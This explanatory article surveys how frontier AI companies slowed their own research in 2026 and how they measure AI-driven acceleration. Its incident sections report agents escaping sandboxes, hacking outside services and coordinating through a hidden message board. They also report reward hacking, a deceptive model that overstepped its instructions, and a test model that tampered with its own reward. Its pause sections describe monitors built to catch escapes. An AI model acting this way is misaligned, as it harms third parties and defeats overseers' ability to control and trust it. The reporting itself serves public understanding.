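# Internal research slowdowns by AI companies in response to signs of accelerating AI progress

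## What does it mean for an AI company to slow its own research?

An internal research slowdown is a deliberate, temporary cut that an AI company makes in its own work on more capable models. The company may postpone a training run, limit the computing power its researchers use, or stop its own engineers from using its newest model for some weeks. The term applies to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Such slowdowns became a subject of serious discussion in 2026 because these companies now use their own models to build the next ones, and some of their leaders believe this has begun to speed up progress.

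### From raw data to released product

A company begins building a frontier model with pretraining, in which it runs a huge quantity of text and other data through a neural network. After each batch, it adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the network predicts the data slightly better. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the product as "grown more than designed". The company repeats this simple step an enormous number of times, and the model develops abilities that nobody programmed. Large training runs are therefore experiments, and Pachocki admits that the results sometimes surprise OpenAI.

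Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader may also score the model's conduct against a written specification of how it should behave, and Pachocki notes that this grader is usually another AI. Tests then measure what the model can do, such as breaking into computers, and examine its alignment, meaning whether it tries to do the right thing by human standards.

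An AI company's own staff usually get a new model before the public does. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, often before or without public release. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, put the gap between internal use and release at weeks to months, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that a company may never release a model at all. Companies have a strong motive to use models internally. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable labour, so a model that can do their work helps the leading company extend its lead.

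AI systems now do part of the work at most of these stages. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop of researchers from frontier developers and outside experts. It reports that language models filter training data, judge outputs in safety training and grade solutions to problems at massive scale. It also reports that one company employee had used internal tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks for training future models. Less than a year later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and an automated reviewer read each proposed change before it was accepted.

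"Automated AI research" is the general term for work on building better AI (coding, designing experiments and running them) that AI systems do instead of people. Toner and colleagues divide the human jobs roughly in two. Research engineers write and debug the code for experiments, keep runs from crashing and assemble datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Automation became established in the engineering work first and has been gradually spreading to the science. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that people are still clearly better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

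### A spectrum of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Writers use the term in a narrow and a wide sense, which can make them seem to disagree more than they do. Anthropic's June 2026 essay reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." Three months later, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Models did improve over that summer, but the two statements differ partly because they define the term differently.

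Amodei (2026) made the wide sense explicit that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The spectrum starts with tasks that companies have given to models for years, such as writing code that filters data or making the arithmetic on their chips more efficient. It ends with a model that builds its successor, which builds its own successor, while no human intervenes or understands what is going on. Amodei calls that extreme "full" recursive self-improvement, and he thinks AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon. It is also a stated target, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

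Current practice falls between using AI to filter data and fully automating research, and the easiest way to place a given case is by what people still contribute. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment themselves. The agents did far more than filter data, but humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

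Observers disagree about how far along the spectrum the trouble starts. Toner and colleagues report that some see the early stages of a feedback loop, while others see a tool about as important as the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Anthropic argues that progress could compound well short of full automation, because even if Claude never learns to pick good problems, each researcher who hands over everything else can direct far more work than before. But under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the slowest remaining part of a process limits the speed of the whole. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck once Claude was producing large amounts of code.

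### What counts as slowing down

People use the word "pause" for several measures that have quite different effects.

A company can delay a model's public release without slowing its research. In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Yet Anthropic's research teams had been using a preview version since at least March, when the company polled them on how much the model raised their output. From outside, a company that withholds a model can appear to have slowed down even as its research speeds up.

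Capabilities research aims to make models more able, as opposed to safer or better understood. A company can slow it by moving researchers to other work, by setting a research compute cap (a limit on the computing power it may spend on AI research, including experiments, research agents and training runs), or by delaying a training run. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a pretraining run by at least six weeks, though Lifland notes that the rest of its research continued. Capabilities research and safety research overlap. Pachocki observes that progress on alignment has mostly been tied to general progress, and gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was key to training the early AI assistants. So a company that cuts capabilities research probably loses some safety research too, and a company that wants to look restrained could relabel much of its capabilities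 research as safety research.

When a company pauses internal deployment, its staff stop using a model and continue their research with older tools. A milder form is a waiting period, a set time after training when staff may not use a new model for capabilities research, though they may test it or perhaps sell it. Both measures interrupt the loop in which one generation of models helps develop the next.

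Halting all development would end training and capabilities research altogether. Amodei rejects this as "both infeasible and undesirable", and even the best-known demand for a pause fell well short of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not agree on one quickly. It also said explicitly that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general, so labs could have kept working on the models they had.

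The term "internal research slowdown" covers cuts to a company's capabilities research, including training, and to its internal deployment. It does not cover a delayed release alone or a permanent halt. "Pacing", which caught on in mid-2026, is a broader term for limiting the rate of AI progress without stopping it, whether by one company, a group of companies, or a government. Amodei's September essay pairs pacing with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees and can confirm that it keeps its commitments.

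### The case for moving early

Earlier proposals tied a pause to dangerous capabilities. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The newer argument starts from acceleration evidence, meaning any sign that AI's contribution to AI research is making capabilities grow faster than before. Such signs may well appear before any single model is dangerous, and they are easier to misread than dangerous capabilities are. The argument that a company should act on them anyway, and sooner than a government would, has four premises.

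1. **Companies see the evidence first.** Public benchmarks measure what models can do. They cannot show how much models speed up the making of other models, and for that, Anthropic argues, one needs data from inside the companies. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures, and they warn that an enormous acceleration could take place in secret.
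2. **Early action matters if growth feeds on itself.** Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk from September 2023, suggested that full automation of AI research might make software progress ten times as fast. At that rate, a month of hesitation would let through as much software progress as ten months did before.
3. **A company can undo its own pause.** Anthropic grants that a single lab could stop immediately. It would need no treaty or statute to begin, and none to resume. An early pause therefore has option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more.
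4. **A mistaken pause costs less than a mistaken government order.** The company bears most of the cost of its own error, whereas an order binds every developer and may outlive the reason for it. Fist and Khan fear that public alarm could push politicians into "ill-thought-out or even draconian policies", and they point to a proposed ban on AI data centres that would hold back the useful applications of AI along with the research.

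If the premises hold, the evidence threshold is lower for a company than for a government, where the threshold is the probability of danger at which acting becomes better than waiting. Early access to the evidence and compounding growth are reasons for someone to act soon. One reason for a company to be the one to act is that it can reverse a mistaken slowdown with little harm.

Experts openly disagree about whether growth will compound. Workshop participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards high automation or a much earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle this, because each camp interprets the data using its own assumptions about how research works. If the plateau comes early, a company loses little by waiting for better evidence.

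Pachocki writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and hopes that voluntary slowdowns become commonplace until the industry has shared safety standards. Anthropic was more reserved in June. It expected to slow down if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but thought that pausing alone would mainly change which company was in the lead.

That reservation points to the most obvious doubt, which is that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next developer, to a less careful rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) raises this problem in its headline. A company also has a conflict of interest when it judges its own research, and Lifland would rather let the government block dangerous training than trust companies to weigh the public risks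 and benefits of their own activities. And a company whose influence depends on staying near the front has to keep racing, which Mowshowitz (2026) objects to in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* because it induces others to race as well.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 essays

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023 collected more than 31,000 signatures, but the institute's *Statement* (2026) acknowledges that the labs did not heed it. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI ...". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that employees of the leading developers asked the US government on 28 July to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Between September and the end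 of November, Pachocki and Amodei moved from wanting the option to wanting to use it, though Amodei still held that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

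## Which slowdowns have AI companies carried out so far?

Before Pachocki and Amodei publicly argued for slowing down, their companies had already done so on a small scale. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their training or testing during 2026. Nearly everything outsiders know about these episodes comes from the companies' announcements, several of which came after most of the work had resumed.

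### Anthropic's repairs in the spring

The earliest steps were modest, and Anthropic described them only at the end of August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed in February that Mythos Preview, a model then in reinforcement learning, was reward hacking, or earning high scores without doing tasks as intended. The model had started leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy of the model saved before these habits developed, and changed the training tasks.

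A larger interruption came in April. Anthropic's teams were producing reinforcement-learning environments faster than ever, and the company couldn't vet them quickly enough. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide on each one, which created a backlog. Anthropic also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons through a problem. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

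The company therefore froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the underlying software and put every repaired environment through a new review. It flagged faults in more than 10% of the environments in use. This freeze was much narrower than a halt to training.

In the same month Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic says it made the effort partly because its own use of autonomous agents had outgrown the existing controls. The spring measures were therefore partly a response to automation inside the company, although Anthropic presents them as repairs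 and security work.

### OpenAI's pause in August

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, and that the agents had been cooperating for months through a message board OpenAI's staff didn't know about. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in to investigate, described the agents as pursuing a high test score rather than a longer-term scheme.

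Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers whenever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could restart.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Under OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security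 requirements.

OpenAI disclosed the broadest measure on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold at the time, with no restart date. Forlini calls this the first time OpenAI paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

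OpenAI continued much of its work during the slowdown, including smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, and products for customers. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources towards safety. This fits the order in which work restarted, as OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects into more secure environments before other Astra projects.

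In announcing the pause, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results, and added that "rapid progress in our internal research" made the work more urgent. Company representatives also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The Astra finding would have obliged OpenAI to act anyway, because its framework required it to halt further development at the Critical level until safeguards were ready. Faster progress therefore played some part, but OpenAI does not claim that it would have paused for that reason alone.

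Some of the changes outlasted the pause. Automated monitors now cover all reinforcement learning and tool-using tests of OpenAI's more capable models, using about 20% as much computing power as the models they monitor. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A rule like this may cause many short pauses that people outside the company don't hear about.

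The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning about its cyber capabilities and 16 days after announcing the training pause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations got access first and paying customers were to follow within days, while OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, written in August, Mowshowitz welcomed the slowdown but observed that OpenAI had no interest in an extended pause and that Altman still wanted to release Astra soon.

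The pause may have been genuine despite the quick release. OpenAI had promised to wait for better safeguards, which engineers can sometimes build in a few weeks. But outsiders could not judge whether they had. When OpenAI announced the pause, it had not yet published a full technical account of the Hugging Face attack, and Forlini concluded that without one it was hard to tell whether the new protections were adequate. The outside groups' job was to review the incident, not to confirm that a training run had stopped.

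### Anthropic's pause in August

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet during tests. By the next day it had identified three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An outside testing environment had been left open to the internet by mistake. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, which deliberately gave the model internet access.

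Anthropic then went beyond the tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. When it announced this on 31 August, most reinforcement learning had already resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until people could review them by hand or engineers finished a better monitor. During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier, a small model that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. In evaluations, the classifier blocks the attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

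Anthropic paused training, even though the incidents occurred in tests, because it reasoned that badly made practice tasks can teach a model to cheat, and that a model which has learned to cheat may take harmful shortcuts elsewhere. To test this, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit, then put it into simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems, and it would also tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. This is decent evidence for pausing faulty environments in particular, though the company designed and ran the experiment itself and does not think cheating is the only cause of such incidents.

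Some people in the industry credited the pauses to the employees' open letter of 28 July. The letter may have influenced the training pause, but Anthropic had stopped its cyber evaluations five days before it appeared. Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses as a first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Anthropic's pause illustrates his concern, since the public learned of it only when most of it was over. Gizmodo accused the developers of paying lip service to a coordinated slowdown while continuing to train and deploy new models.

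### The model OpenAI shelved in September

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). That made these faults more serious, because a user who leaves a model to work alone will find it harder to notice when it lies or oversteps.

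OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, but less than four weeks later it refused to release a successor that behaved badly. OpenAI may have treated the two differently because a company can restrict who uses a dangerous skill, whereas a dishonest model is a problem for every user. Withholding the successor presumably had some downside for OpenAI, but customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before.

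Shelving a product is a release decision, not an internal research slowdown. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as in the products it ships, but the announced decision was about the launch. That decision is better evidence that a developer will sometimes act on failures in its own tests.

### Anthropic's measures in November

In his September essay, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, responded favourably, although Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. On 30 November, Amodei announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone.

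The most prominent slowdown was Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and he said he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He also said the delay was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat widely used encryption. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought the claims overblown.

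Smaller research projects continued. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points to a footnote in which Amodei expects this work to make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay". Even by Anthropic's own account, the time lost is therefore less than six weeks, and outside forecasters put it far lower.

Anthropic also moved staff. In the preceding months it had indefinitely reassigned dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models efficiently). It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These transfers could matter more than the delay, because a postponed run can start at full strength in January, while a research team that has lost people stays slower until they return or the company replaces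 them.

The waiting period was the measure aimed most directly at AI improving AI. As an experiment, Anthropic will not use a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models.

Two other restraints applied to models that already existed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which filter out harmful requests, were not good enough. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei gave both as examples of costly delays the company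 had accepted.

Press reports tended to conflate these measures. The six-week delay applied to a model that Anthropic had not begun to pretrain, but CyberScoop described it as a delay to a model's public release, and Nolan's headline also mentions a release. Customers lost nothing they already had, and Anthropic had released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, three weeks earlier.

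In the LessWrong comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes questioned whether the pause changed Anthropic's schedule. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models, in which case it would have spent the next weeks and the computing power on their later training anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic was also better placed to answer the doubt than either company had been in August. By November it had embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, who may be able to find out whether Anthropic really delayed the run. It is unclear whether they can also establish what Anthropic would have done without the pause.

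It is less clear whether the November measures were a response to evidence of acceleration. In September, the first reason Amodei gave for slowing down was that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. A few weeks before the November announcement, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei had such evidence in mind, but the reasons he gave for the delay itself were security and alignment, and a company could want better security even if AI progress were not accelerating.

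### The disputed cryptography request

The last case is a reported government request. In December 2026 the New York Times wrote that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their research on cryptography. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the companies were to confine any further research to a small team in close contact with the agency. None of the parties had confirmed the request.

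VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause research on the mathematics behind encryption, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that this research was progressing much faster than they expected. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the work.

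On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said that the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected and that there was no immediate threat. They did not announce a pause. Three days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

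It is therefore unclear whether any work stopped. A pause in code-breaking work would have done little to slow AI development anyway, because it contributes little to building better models. VandeHei also claims that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, companies have slowed down on other occasions because the government wanted them to, without telling the public.

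### Other developers

Much less is public about the other frontier developers. Early in September, Nolan counted Anthropic as only the second leading developer to reveal a training pause, after OpenAI. Meta had a similar reason to pause. In August it disclosed that a model under development had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration error. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), which reports the disclosure, mentions no pause in Meta's training. Google took part in the cryptography talks, and Musk welcomed Amodei's September proposal, but neither is a slowdown at Google DeepMind or SpaceX. No comparable case is known from a Chinese developer either. The lack of disclosures is only weak evidence that these companies haven't slowed down, because Anthropic didn't disclose its own April freeze until the end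 of August.

### Incidents prompted more slowdowns than acceleration did

| Case in 2026 | What prompted it | What stopped | For how long | Response to acceleration evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty practice tasks and growing security risks | Changes to training environments; most new product features | About a month for the environments | Indirectly |
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack; Astra's cyber capabilities | Some reinforcement learning; some work with Astra | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | In small part |
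| Anthropic, August | Unauthorised actions during tests | Cyber evaluations; high-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some environments | No |
| OpenAI, September | Failed alignment tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | No |
| Anthropic, November | A higher standard for security and alignment | Pretraining of the next model; some releases and internal use | At least six weeks for pretraining | Probably in part |
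| Cryptography, December | Fear of broken encryption | Unknown | Unknown | No |

No company in these six cases slowed down solely because of evidence that AI progress was accelerating. Anthropic's November measures come closest, mainly because they included a waiting period that only makes sense as a response to models helping to build their successors. Its April freeze arguably comes close too, since Anthropic was making training environments faster than people could check them. OpenAI mentioned rapid internal progress in August, but a hacking incident and its own safety rules gave it stronger reasons to stop. The other slowdowns were responses to incidents, failed tests or the risk of misuse.

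Slowing down early is harder for companies than pausing after an incident, because evidence of acceleration is easier to dispute and less embarrassing to ignore. The August pauses show that a frontier developer can stop part of its training at short notice and restart within weeks. They provide little evidence about whether a developer would do so before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic's unfinished delay is so far the only real test of that.

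## What evidence of acceleration do companies see before anyone else?

OpenAI and Anthropic track several signs of accelerating research and published some of their figures in 2026. Most of these figures measure a single activity, such as writing code or running agents, rather than how fast models improve. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI warns that the easiest numbers to collect can be hard to interpret.

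### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code, up from the low single digits in early 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its software cannot trace every line Claude wrote, and people did not type all the remaining lines by hand. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

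These numbers show that AI writes most of the engineers' code, but not how much sooner the engineers finish their work. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. AI's share of the code also can't rise much further once it is close to 100%, even if research keeps speeding up.

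### Output per engineer

Anthropic reports in an essay that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Later in the essay, it gives the same eightfold increase for code shipped per quarter, but compared with 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025, so the figure can't be exact for both baselines. Anthropic also calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

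Companies can survey their staff. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

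Both measures are hard to apply to work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on this, so it gained the value of the fixes rather than four years of saved work.

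### Why ten times the code is not ten times the progress

Suppose a research project takes 20 weeks: ten of coding and ten of running experiments on the company's chips. If AI makes the coding ten times faster but the experiments take as long as before, the project takes 1 + 10 = 11 weeks, which is about 1.8 times as fast.

Amdahl's law gives the general formula. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

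1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. With *p* = 0.5, even infinitely fast coding could not make the project more than twice as fast. A team could start other projects while it waits for results, but they would all compete for the same chips.

Experiments now take up ten of the 11 weeks, so improvements there matter much more. If researchers chose experiments well enough to cut those ten weeks by a factor of 2.3, the project would take 5.3 weeks, 3.7 times as fast as at the start. Raising the coding speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold would save less than one week. A company looking for early signs of acceleration should therefore pay more attention to how well AI picks experiments than to how much code it writes.

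### What METR found when it measured developers

METR's first trial, in early 2025, is the best-known evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), and developers' estimates of how much AI sped them up were about 40 percentage points too high.

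That result is now out of date because the models have improved a great deal since then. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial were now 18% faster with AI, although the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

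METR believes these figures understate the gain. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason, and one admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The people and tasks that AI helps most were therefore missing from the data.

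METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to work without AI. METR (2026) estimated from records of coding sessions that the tasks for which seven of its technical staff used AI would have taken them about 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. It treats this as a soft upper limit on their overall gain, because doing some tasks in a tenth of the time doesn't mean people create ten times as much value.

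METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was three times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour, saving a lot of time on something the project barely needed.

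The survey has its own weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who know how wrong such estimates can be, reported the smallest gains of any group. Still, a gain of somewhat under twofold is more believable for early 2026 than either the old 19% slowdown or Anthropic's fourfold estimate. METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers rather than the people doing the work.

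### Hours of agent work

OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running. The figure measures running time, not output, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described it as more than three days of research output per human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure adds up the hours of agents working side by side. A researcher who leaves four agents running all day gets four agent-workdays even if all of them fail. A faster agent that finished the same work in half the time would lower the figure.

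The trend is more informative than the level. Before June, agents at OpenAI ran for less time in total than people worked, so the ratio of agent time to human working time more than tripled in a few months. Use also varied widely among researchers. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day, while one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

Other OpenAI figures more closely reflect what the agents achieve. The agents' success rate on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments each in August than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power, so the increase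 wasn't all due to AI.

Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and one support team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. These signs are modest, but they may be among the more reliable because nobody was trying to raise or lower the numbers. They suggest that agents have removed a real source of delay.

### Choosing and running experiments

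Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement on 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude only what had happened up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude or the researcher had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

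The improvement is evidence of progress, but the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic had selected moments when the researchers went wrong. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), working outside the large AI companies, built a fairer comparison. They wrote eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, runs the experiments, so a model can't do better just by writing better code. Each attempt gets at most 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

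Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, at least two for each task, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They compared how much computing time a model and the best expert needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

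The models' final scores showed no such acceleration. Measured by the quality of the best result, regardless of computing time, progress doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models now reach a good result much sooner, which matters more to a company that is mainly short of computing power. The steady pace of improvement in their final results matters more to a company that needs better ideas.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions. A bigger limitation is that the tasks came with a quick and accurate score, which researchers at the frontier rarely have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small to be sure of the effect.

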